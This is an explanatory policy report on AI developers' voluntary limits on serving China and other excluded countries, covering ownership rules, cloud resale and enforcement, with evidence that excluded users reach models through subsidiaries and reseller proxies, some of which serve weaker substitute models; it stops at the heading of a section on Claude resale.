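# Voluntary limits on giving frontier AI models to particular countries: whether they last and how they can be monitored

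## What is a voluntary limit on access by country?

A voluntary limit on access by country is a policy, not required by law, under which an AI developer refuses to supply its models to people or companies in particular countries. The most debated limits are those on China's access to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Neither Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, nor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers its services in China.

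Developers use the term "unsupported region" for a country or territory where their terms of service forbid use of their products. They don't always list these regions. OpenAI, for example, lists only the countries where it supports its services, so any country not on that list is unsupported.

### How a hosted model reaches its users

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, sort models by whether the developer publishes the weights. If it does, the model is called open-weight, and the public can download, run and alter it. Otherwise, customers use the model through a chat website or an API, an interface that lets their software send requests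 to the model on the provider's servers.

Suppose a translation firm in Lyon builds an app on Claude. When a user enters a sentence, the firm's software sends it through the API with a key that identifies the firm's account. The provider's machines run the model and send text back. The weights stay on those machines. According to Tech Policy Press, frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic typically sit on servers in the United States, and users abroad get access to a capability without possessing the technology.

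Often another company stands between the developer and the customer. Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock and Google sells it through Vertex AI, and each company hosts and manages its own service. Anthropic states in its service terms that the technology it supplies for these services gives it no access to a customer's instance, including the inputs and outputs. The chain then runs from the developer to the cloud company, to the business customer, and to that customer's own users, and the developer knows less about each party than about the one before. The chain can also include a party the developer never approved, such as a reseller proxy, which forwards requests from excluded users through accounts that a provider accepts. Chinese users call such a proxy a "transfer station", and researchers call it a "shadow API".

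Every request goes to the provider's servers, so the provider can stop answering. It can close one account or switch off a model for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The US government had restricted access by foreign persons, and Anthropic announced that it could not separate these users from others at short notice, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown.

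A developer cannot cut off a country's access to a model once its weights are published, because other people hold copies on their own machines. The developer's only recourse is to enforce its licence. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the licence would help much, since copyright probably does not protect weights. A country limit is therefore practical only for models whose weights the developer keeps.

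Even there, withdrawal stops only future answers. A customer keeps the answers it already has, and it may have collected them to train its own model. Training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they forbid customers to do it to build a rival.

### Company decision, government request, legal order

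Three kinds of limit can look the same to a customer who is refused access. A company may set the limit itself, as Anthropic did in September 2025 when it barred Chinese-controlled firms wherever they operate. It may also adopt the limit because a government asked. Mayer Brown describes a developer that previewed its new models to the US government in June 2026 and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Finally, a government may order the limit through an export control, a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. The Commerce Department did this in its letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026, which required a licence before any foreign person could use the two models.

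Companies could decide which countries got access mainly because US export law had developed around things that move. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the industry came to rely on. Under these opinions, a foreigner who uses software remotely on a cloud service has not received an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an attempt to close a perceived "cloud loophole". Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought the bureau lacked this power, which makes the June letter legally contestable.

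A company's list of unsupported regions can include both voluntary exclusions and ones that sanctions require. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, names mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela among the places that Anthropic does not serve. US sanctions would restrict Anthropic in Cuba, Iran and North Korea even if it wanted to offer service there, whereas its exclusion of mainland China and Hong Kong is mostly its own choice. Only the voluntary exclusions are evidence of whether companies keep limits that they are free to drop.

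The line between a company's choice and a government's request is even less clear. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that AI companies want government contracts and that the status of trusted partner has commercial value. It adds, in the context of the June order, that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". A company that agrees under those conditions is acting voluntarily only in a weak sense. The distinction still matters because the three kinds of limit end differently. A company can repeal its own rule at any time, a request lapses when officials stop asking, and an order stands until the government lifts it or a court strikes it down.

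### The limit as a contract term

Developers write country limits into their terms of service, which are contracts with their customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, incorporate its supported regions policy by reference, so customers must follow it. Customers accept the terms by consenting electronically or by starting to use the service. They must also cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service, and they may not resell access without approval. A separate clause covers export law and sanctions.

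The contract allows Anthropic to suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the regional policy, but does not require it to. Under another clause, Anthropic does not lose a right by delaying its use, so it could leave a known breach alone for a year and then close the account. It can also rewrite the terms, normally on 30 days' notice.

The usual penalty for a customer who breaks the terms is losing the account. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that AI developers had suspended some violators but had not sued any for damages or an injunction, and they suspect this is because developers doubt they would win. The terms also bind only those who accepted them, which excludes a third party who gets a model's outputs elsewhere. Under Anthropic's liability clause, a damages claim against a customer would generally exclude lost profits and be capped at the fees that customer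 paid in the previous twelve months.

A provider normally faces no penalty for carelessly serving an excluded company or dropping the exclusion, because the only other party to the contract is a customer who got what it wanted. The provider might still get into legal trouble for what it told the public. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, partly over allegedly misleading statements to consumers and the public. That case concerns safety procedures, so it is at most a hint that a false claim about country limits might one day have legal consequences.

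### Location, ownership and vetting

Take an invented firm, Northlake Robotics, with a parent company in Shenzhen and a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore.

A limit by location depends on where the customer is. If a company based in Shenzhen has an office in Singapore, the provider refuses the Shenzhen office but serves the Singapore one. Nothing technical then stops the engineers in Singapore from running the parent company's requests and sending back the answers. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Anthropic tightened its restrictions because companies from restricted regions had continued to use Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

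An ownership rule restricts access according to who controls a customer, wherever the customer is located. Anthropic's version excludes organisations subject to control from an unsupported region, including any that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. This also excludes Northlake's Singapore office. If its Shenzhen parent reduced its stake to 45 percent, the ownership threshold would no longer settle the case, and the provider would have to judge whether the parent still controlled the subsidiary in some other way. An internet address can't show this, so the provider needs a know-your-customer check, the kind banks have whole departments for, which verifies a customer's identity, and for companies their ownership, before or during service.

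Under vetted access, the developer or a government approves each user before release, and everyone else waits, even a bakery in Ohio with no connection to China. Both Northlake offices would have to apply. So would a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and works for a locally owned bank, whom neither of the other rules excludes. Unlike a rule based on geography, vetting can take account of what somebody intends to do, but it gives a few decision-makers a great deal of discretion. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

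### Reasons and objections

Anthropic defends its ownership rule mainly by arguing that Chinese-controlled companies can be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer, and that applications they build on Claude could end up serving the military. It also cites the legal and regulatory risks of operating in certain regions, as well as distillation. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports the company's worry that distilled copies may lack the original's safeguards. Cyber misuse is a further reason. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of a cyber operation against about thirty targets.

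These reasons do not all support the same rule. Fear of compelled cooperation supports a rule based on ownership, since a parent company in Shenzhen can pressure a subsidiary anywhere. Cyber misuse is a much weaker argument for restricting access by country, because criminals live everywhere, and a better one for vetted access. The concern about distillation applies to rival developers who send enormous numbers of requests, not to a student in Hong Kong who wants help with an essay.

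The most immediate objection is that the student is still excluded. Inc. Russia describes Russian subscribers to Claude's $200-a-month plan who lost their accounts in October 2026 after more than a year of use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in while they travel. Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictive terms of use also chill good-faith research and constrain competition, though they are criticizing such terms in general, especially bans on building competing models.

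Other critics doubt that the limits achieve much. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026), a newspaper column about the June order, argued that cutting foreigners off mostly draws the world's attention to China's open-source alternatives. RUSI likewise expects restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models. This is a good argument about customers in Jakarta or Nairobi, but it bears less directly on whether a laboratory in Beijing can get the particular model it has been refused.

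Some also suspect companies of presenting commercial interest as security. Anthropic's announcement gives them some reason to, since it lists among its concerns that excluded firms could use its models to compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the developers who complain of distillation are themselves accused of taking other people's data, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle with authors over allegedly pirated books (Fortune, 2026). The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but the security risk could still be real. Motive also matters in practice, because a limit that suits a company's business will probably last as long as it continues to do so.

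### Four tests of whether a limit holds

People who say that a limit "holds" may mean any of four things.

1. The rule stays in force. Anyone can check this by reading the current terms.
2. The rule covers new products and sales channels. A ban that applies to the chat website but not to the API, or to direct customers but not to cloud customers, has a hole in it. Anthropic (2024) already restricted customers on Google's cloud to supported countries in its terms of March that year.
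3. The company enforces the rule. Outsiders see little of this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that by 12 November 2026 Anthropic had given no total for its identity checks or account closures.
4. The excluded party actually lacks the capability. For Northlake, this means that the engineers in Shenzhen have neither the model itself nor another one that does the job as well.

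The evidence gets harder to obtain with each test on the list. For the third, an outsider would need verification, meaning evidence that lets one party confirm that another is keeping a rule without having to trust it. For the fourth, the outsider would need to know which models people in a place like Shenzhen are actually using. The result of the fourth test is also a matter of degree, since an excluded firm may still have access that is slow, expensive or likely to end suddenly.

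A limit can stay in force without keeping the capability from those it excludes. Anthropic's ownership rule had applied for ten months when Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, described reports that ByteDance and Ant Group, two of China's largest technology companies, had used overseas entities and cloud services to get around the restrictions. Better enforcement might close those routes, but even if the provider shut out every excluded customer, somebody else could publish an equally capable open-weight model.

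## Which developers limit access by country, and how have their rules changed?

Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to serve customers in China, but as of November 2026 only Anthropic also refuses Chinese-controlled companies in other countries. OpenAI and Google have sold to the Singapore subsidiaries of large Chinese groups, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to Chinese companies under its own policy. A firm in Shenzhen that OpenAI turns away may therefore be able to buy a similar model from Microsoft.

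### Anthropic

Anthropic's country rule began as a list of places where it had launched. In 2023, a few months after releasing its chat website, Claude.ai, the company opened the site to users in 95 countries. As VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada* pointed out, Canada was missing. Google did not offer Bard, its chatbot at the time, in Canada either, although OpenAI offered ChatGPT there. Nobody thought Canada was a security threat, but a company may leave a country off its list because of local regulation or because it hasn't launched there yet. The early lists are therefore weak evidence of a deliberate policy towards China.

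The list soon applied beyond Anthropic's own website. By March 2024 Anthropic was referring customers on Google's cloud to it as well.

The ownership rule followed on 4 September 2025. It took effect immediately and covered organisations that reached Claude through a cloud company as well as direct customers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. The headline names four countries, but the rule covers control from any jurisdiction where Anthropic does not permit its products. It excludes, for example, a firm in Spain whose parent company is in Venezuela. The location and ownership rules use the same list of supported countries, so if Anthropic added Venezuela to the list, the Spanish firm would immediately become eligible.

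In the announcement, Anthropic also repeated its call for strong export controls. It had just accepted a restriction that its competitors had not, and a law could apply that restriction to all of them.

An AFP report, carried in TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*, quoted Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China. He called Anthropic's rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. He expected only a modest commercial effect, partly because the affected Chinese groups were already choosing local models. He also thought the rule would raise the question of whether other developers should follow, but OpenAI and Google had not done so ten months later.

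In 2026 Anthropic worked mostly on enforcement. In April it began identity screening, which can require a user to provide a government ID and a selfie. In July, after reports that Chinese firms had found ways around the ban, it expanded its detection systems and closed offending accounts around the world, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

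The latest version of the rule dates from 12 November 2026. Anthropic gave customers notice of it on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update*, which linked to the Supported Regions Policy, where the country rules are set out. Some Russian media reported a new ban. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, identified majority control as the key change but also reported Anthropic's position that it was only clarifying existing rules.

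Anthropic is right on the main point, because it had excluded majority-controlled companies since September 2025. The same provisions may also have appeared in a version dated 12 May 2026. That date is less certain than the others because it comes from Al-Manar's *أنثروبيك توضح قيود استخدام Claude في روسيا والصين* (2026), a Lebanese report that drew on the Russian broadcaster RT, which relied on a Russian technology site.

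#### Who the current rule excludes

Under its current policy, Anthropic supports only the countries it lists. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) quotes this provision and describes the resulting exclusions.

The first bars anyone physically in an unsupported country from using Claude, even if their employer is an accepted customer elsewhere. An engineer from the translation firm in Lyon would lose access during a business trip to Shanghai. The policy also excludes every organisation registered or headquartered in an unsupported country and all its staff, so a Shenzhen company's sales representative in Paris can't use Claude for work. Finally, it excludes companies controlled, directly or indirectly, by owners from unsupported countries, wherever those companies are registered.

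These exclusions apply to the Claude.ai website, the coding tool Claude Code, the Cowork service and the API. They also apply when a customer buys Claude from a partner cloud or an outside reseller.

The location rule affects companies that nobody suspects of Chinese control. According to *Microsoft sells OpenAI models to China's biggest tech firms* (2026), an article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted, JPMorgan Chase removed Claude from the approved AI tools for its Hong Kong staff after reviewing the wording of Anthropic's terms, and Goldman Sachs made a similar move.

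Citizenship alone still does not bar an employee of an independent company in a supported country from using Claude (The Geek, *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*, 2026).

The rules are less clear for owners, such as a Chinese citizen who has lived in Singapore for twenty years and owns 60 percent of a software company there. Anthropic's 2025 example of control was majority ownership by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, which does not describe an individual owner. 72news.ru describes the new policy as covering control by citizens of unsupported states, which would bar the firm from using Claude. The Geek writes of persons "from" unsupported regions, which could refer to nationality or residence. If the policy is based on citizenship, this person could be barred from using Claude as the company's owner, even though their nationality would not prevent them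 from using it as an employee.

A company remains eligible if its Chinese investors have only a small stake and no control. This may be one reason Anthropic still told investors that new US restrictions on China-linked customers could hurt its business.

Anthropic's contract also requires a customer's own users to comply with the regional policy, so the Lyon firm may not offer its Claude-based app to readers in Shanghai. The terms treat a breach of this policy less severely than a breach of law. Anthropic can terminate the contract immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to serve a customer. If the customer has only broken the regional policy, Anthropic can suspend access at once but generally has to give 30 days' notice before terminating. A customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims that arise from violations of the usage policy or the resale ban, but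 that clause does not mention the regional policy.

#### What Anthropic has published about enforcement

Users report inconsistent outcomes. EconoTimes described one who passed a review with a Chinese passport and later lost access. Another passed on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others kept using Claude after checks that involved Chinese passports. The users reported these outcomes themselves, and the differences might be due to where each person was or whom they worked for.

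The closest thing to an enforcement figure comes from Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that customers Anthropic had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. The figure covers all types of violation, and Anthropic did not say how much came from excluded countries.

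*The China Clause*, a newsletter summary by CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), reports that the company admitted in the same filing that its compliance measures had not always been effective and that third parties had circumvented its controls. The listing may have prompted some of the tightening. Kommersant reports that Anthropic, as it prepared to go public, wanted to drop customers who were breaking the regional policy.

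### OpenAI

OpenAI also has a list of supported countries. Under its *Supported countries and territories*, anyone who uses its services outside the listed countries, or offers them to others there, may lose their account.

In June 2026 OpenAI's list left out China, Hong Kong, Russia and the other main places that Anthropic excludes. The companies differ over a few poorer or war-torn countries. OpenAI serves Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, but Anthropic does not, according to 72news.ru. OpenAI includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions". Anthropic excludes Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, according to Al-Manar.

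OpenAI tightened its limits most in mid-2024, when it began to enforce its existing rule more seriously. Its list of supported countries already left out China, but developers there had been using the API anyway. In June, OpenAI emailed them to say it would block API traffic from unsupported regions from 9 July.

OpenAI has not adopted an ownership rule. In July 2026 it told the *Financial Times* that it blocked direct access from mainland China but let some Chinese-owned companies use its services in places where it could enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. It added, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access" (quoted in The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*).

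That sentence doesn't quite answer Anthropic, whose rule depends mainly on who controls a company and doesn't affect most individual foreigners in supported countries. OpenAI's argument about safeguards is better. A provider that knows who its customers are can watch for suspicious use and act on it, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when it suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba. It suspected them of distillation and reported the activity to the US government.

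The Alibaba case also supports refusing customers at the start, because those users had access until OpenAI noticed a problem, and they kept the answers they had collected. Monitoring suits a provider that worries mostly about misuse it can detect in time, but a provider that worries about a single large extraction of training data has more reason to refuse the customer.

### Sales to Chinese groups through Singapore

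OpenAI made its statement in response to a *Financial Times* investigation into three of China's largest technology groups. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they had supplied AI models and services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba disputes the accusation and has asked a US court to remove it from the list.

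The sales were legal because US export controls apply to named entities and named places. Singapore is not restricted, and a subsidiary registered there counts as a Singaporean business, so it can sign contracts that its parent in Hangzhou or Shenzhen cannot. US rules also do not bar every company on the 1260H list from using American AI software. The Next Web notes that the government blocked direct access to a few frontier models, including GPT-5.6, but had no general ban on firms with headquarters in China. The Commerce Department's older advice that remote use of software is not an export also helped the sellers.

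So Northlake's Singapore office, which Anthropic would refuse, could apply to OpenAI or Google and might well get an account. That would depend on the provider's judgment, because OpenAI says only that it serves "some" Chinese-owned companies.

The investigation does not prove that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had the best American models. OpenAI and Google confirmed sales in general terms, and the June suspension may already have ended OpenAI's sales to Alibaba. The confirmations also do not show how much of the work was for the Singapore offices and how much was for engineers in China.

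Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants to deny Chinese firms access to the most advanced models wherever they log in. This would turn something close to Anthropic's ownership rule into law and remove OpenAI's discretion to decide that a particular subsidiary is safe to serve. The disagreement depends on whether providers can tell what a subsidiary's parent company is doing with the model's answers, and McGuire's position makes more sense if they can't.

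### Google

Google sells its AI tools in Hong Kong, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs. Google's usage policies forbid customers in Hong Kong and Singapore from distilling its models, according to The Next Web. Google conceded to the *Financial Times* that geographic restrictions alone will not stop a sophisticated user.

A ban on distillation applies to a customer's conduct, so it covers a rival laboratory in California as well as one in Beijing. It doesn't address the fear of forced cooperation with Chinese intelligence. Google can enforce the ban only if it can tell distillation from ordinary heavy use, and MEXC describes the use of model-generated training data as very difficult to police.

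Google's cloud also offers Claude, so two access policies apply on the same platform. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary may be able to buy Google's own models through the platform, but Anthropic's terms exclude it from Claude. Anthropic depends on Google to enforce that exclusion.

### Microsoft

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to Chinese companies through Azure, its cloud service. ByteDance, the Beijing-based owner of TikTok, has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026). The figure comes from unnamed people familiar with the business. It includes ordinary cloud services, so ByteDance must spend less than that on OpenAI's models. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent are also significant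 buyers.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI lets it set its own terms for selling the GPT models abroad. The Next Web's *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* describes Microsoft as setting its own China policy. MEXC reports that OpenAI has privately pressed Microsoft for stronger protection against distillation. OpenAI's country limit therefore does not cover every sales channel, even if nobody breaks a rule.

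A cloud company's sales don't have to work this way. Microsoft also sells other developers' models in China but leaves out Anthropic's Claude, reportedly by choice.

#### The safeguards Microsoft claims

Microsoft keeps OpenAI's models off servers in China. Its Chinese customers use them over the internet through data centres in nearby places such as Singapore. This makes it harder for anyone in China to seize or copy the weights, but it does not restrict who can use the models.

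Microsoft says that it sells only to established companies, never to individual developers, and that it uses automated tools to track how customers use the models. People familiar with the process said that Chinese buyers get no more scrutiny than buyers elsewhere.

Selling only to established companies probably helps against criminals and reseller proxies, because a large firm has a reputation to lose. It makes less sense as a safeguard against distillation, because a large AI developer has far more use for another model's outputs than an individual programmer in China does. ByteDance, for example, makes Doubao, one of China's best-known chatbots.

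#### How large the business is

In July 2025 Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told a sales meeting that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other territory. Revenue there had roughly tripled in the financial year to June 2025, after a 400 percent increase the year before, so it grew about fifteenfold in two years. Bloomberg took the annual figures from a transcript of the meeting, which makes them better evidence than a rumour, though executives tend to exaggerate growth at sales meetings.

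Microsoft's customer base in China was probably small. Its president, Brad Smith, told US lawmakers that China accounted for about 1.5 percent of the company's overall revenue in 2024. Microsoft says its presence in China also helps it keep up with innovation there and serve its international customers.

Most of the Chinese buyers' spending supports their expansion outside China, according to *Microsoft powers ByteDance and other Chinese tech giants with AI models*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. If so, ByteDance's $1 billion in spending is a poor measure of how much people in China use American AI. It is more relevant to limits based on ownership, because a Chinese parent company that builds its foreign products on OpenAI's models is the kind of customer Anthropic decided to give up.

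### Releases to approved users

Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted access to models with strong cyber abilities by choosing the users themselves. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected users through Glasswing, a programme whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to users it selected.

In a vetted release, every user needs approval, so France could be on the supported list without having any approved users. A developer can also exclude China without writing a rule about it, and outsiders can't tell from the published country list who has access. Because the developer can admit more users without amending its terms, policy changes in a vetted release leave less of a public record than changes to a country rule.

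### The four companies compared

The table shows each company's position as of the latest reports, from June to November 2026.

| Developer | Location rule | Ownership rule | Cloud resale | Published enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excludes people and organisations in any country off its list | Since September 2025, excludes companies under majority ownership or control from unsupported regions | Same rules apply to Claude on partner clouds and through resellers | No totals for identity checks or closures; revenue share for violations of all kinds |
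| OpenAI | Excludes any country off its list, including China and Hong Kong | None; serves some Chinese-owned companies in supported countries | Microsoft sets its own terms for the GPT models | Suspension of Alibaba-linked users in June 2026 |
| Google | Sells in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong | None; has supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups | Hosts Claude, which stays under Anthropic's rules | Cites its ban on distillation |
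| Microsoft | Serves Chinese companies from servers outside China | None | Resells OpenAI's models to Chinese companies, but not Claude | Claims automated monitoring |

Anthropic has tightened its rules the most, first with the ownership rule and then with identity checks. OpenAI began enforcing its country list more strictly in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have never had an ownership rule. None of the four companies appears to have loosened a limit on China. The evidence on whether ownership rules last comes only from Anthropic, which had kept its rule for fourteen months by November 2026.

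## Do excluded users get access anyway?

Many excluded users get access anyway. In 2026 people in China could buy cheap access to Claude from resellers, engineers at two of the country's largest technology groups reportedly used it at work, and Anthropic accused four Chinese AI developers of collecting millions of its answers. But nobody has counted the people who gave up, and all of these reports could be true even if the limit turned away nine in ten would-be users.

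### ChatGPT in scientific papers

The best comparison between excluded countries and others is *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024). It estimated how often scientists used an early version of ChatGPT to write the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. OpenAI had kept ChatGPT out of China, Russia and Iran since its launch in November 2022, and users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. China's government had also told its technology companies not to offer ChatGPT. If these barriers worked, abstracts from the excluded countries should show few traces of ChatGPT.

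Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts from before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. The classifier averages the probabilities estimated by four standard text-classification methods and labels an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average is above one half.

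The researchers then tested the classifier on abstracts they had held back from training. It correctly classified about 97 percent of those from biomedical preprints and 94 percent of those from arXiv, which mostly hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science. It also did well on 70 journal articles whose authors had declared that they used AI for writing. GPTZero, a commercial detector, missed about three quarters of these.

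The classifier doesn't seem to have mistaken Chinese authors' English for ChatGPT's, an error that would have invalidated the comparison between countries. Among biomedical preprints from before ChatGPT's release, it flagged 2.35 percent of those from excluded countries and 2.01 percent of those from other countries. On arXiv, it flagged 4.45 percent of the early papers from countries with access and 2.77 percent of those from excluded countries, a difference that would tend to hide extra use in the excluded countries.

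Bao and colleagues applied the classifier to about 340,000 preprints posted between 2019 and March 2024. They estimated that by August 2023 scientists were using ChatGPT on 12.6 percent of new abstracts overall, 22.3 percent in China and 11.1 percent in countries with legal access. Chinese scientists had few legal alternatives then, because Baidu did not open Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, to the general public until the end of that month.

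#### What "7.7% higher" means

In the study's abstract, usage in restricted countries is "7.7% higher", which almost certainly means percentage points. The number comes from a regression in the appendix and is not derived in the main text. In that regression, biomedical preprints posted after ChatGPT's release were 7.7 percentage points more likely to show traces of ChatGPT if their last author worked in an excluded country, after adjustment for the month and for whether the field was computational.

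The main regression counts a paper as excluded only if all its authors were in excluded countries, and it gives a gap of 7.9 points for the biomedical preprints. On arXiv the gap was only 2.2 points. The 7.7-point figure is therefore a result for biomedicine rather than for science in general.

The gap also took time to appear. The main regressions show no significant difference between the two groups of countries up to 5 February 2023, the day before Google introduced a rival chatbot. One appendix regression shows arXiv papers from excluded countries as 2.9 points *less* likely to involve ChatGPT in those first weeks. The barriers may have slowed scientists for a couple of months, until they found ways around them.

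Some of the text the classifier flagged in the later data may have come from other chatbots, because the regressions run to March 2024 and so include seven months in which Chinese scientists could legally have used Ernie Bot. The August 2023 figure for China largely avoids this problem.

#### The objection about demand

Chinese chemists have more use for a tool that polishes English than American chemists do. OpenAI's limit could therefore have halved Chinese use and still left it above the American level.

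Bao and colleagues tried to answer this objection by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher where OpenAI had barred ChatGPT. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because the comparison accounts for language but not for other sources of demand, such as how hard universities push their staff to publish in English. The researchers' statement that they found no evidence that restrictions reduce use is fair. Their stronger claim, that the restrictions proved ineffective in science, assumes that the Asian countries were alike in demand.

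The study also measures a very undemanding kind of access. Polishing an abstract takes one request, and the classifier can't distinguish a scientist who did this once from one who used ChatGPT all day. The model was GPT-3.5, and the data end before OpenAI tightened its enforcement in July 2024. Bao and colleagues add that scientists may be better than other workers at finding workarounds, or more eager to find them. The result later appeared in *Quantitative Science Studies*, as Price (2025) noted in *Where There's a Will There's a Way*. We can't infer from the result how a company would fare against the identity checks of 2026.

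### What reseller proxies deliver

Someone who pays a reseller proxy for GPT-5 may not get it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, audited these services in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026).

The researchers started with the published code for papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used a proxy. The researchers then searched other published code for the same proxies, found more proxies there, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They identified 17 proxy services and 187 papers that used them, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where developers restrict access, such as China.

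Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down by the time the team finished writing.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth between September and December 2025, choosing them for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They bought access to eight models on each service and counted each model on each service as one endpoint, for a total of 24. Three of the models came from OpenAI, three from Google and two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The team put the same questions to the endpoints and to the official versions of the models.

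The largest drop was in the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. The official version answered 83.82 percent correctly, while the versions from the three proxies all scored about 37 percent. On a test of legal reasoning, the proxy versions of the same model scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official one.

#### How often the model is a weaker one

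The team also fingerprinted each endpoint by asking it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints did not match the model they were labeled as. In a trial on models whose identities the team already knew, the method was correct 96 percent of the time.

Only three of the eleven failures seemed to involve a much weaker model, so it would be wrong to conclude that nearly half of these customers got an inferior substitute. In one of the three, a small Qwen model seemed to stand in for GPT-4o-mini, and in the other two, GLM-4, a small Chinese open-weight model, seemed to stand in for GPT-5. Another four failures matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The remaining four involved DeepSeek models, which people in China can use legally, so they have no bearing on American limits.

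Even the two GPT-5 cases are doubtful, because those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics contest, where a model as small as GLM-4 should have done far worse.

An endpoint can pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three proxies even though its MedQA score collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have been running the real model but limiting its reasoning to save money. On one proxy, Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed but lost 40 points on the mathematics contest.

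At least five of the 18 OpenAI and Google endpoints, the ones relevant to judging American limits, were clearly worse than the official product: Gemini 2.5 Flash on three proxies, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-4o-mini on one. The number rises to seven if the GPT-5 substitutions were real. Customers who appear to have access to a frontier model are therefore often using something weaker, though some did get what they paid for.

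Customers have trouble telling which model they got. The small Qwen model scored within two points of GPT-4o-mini on a set of hard science questions and fell well behind only on the mathematics contest, so a buyer who tries a few ordinary requests may not notice the difference. The team also found no relation between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

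The audit did not test Claude, and its findings about quality cover only three services that researchers happened to use in published code. Claude's resellers could be better or worse than those three.

### The resale market for Claude

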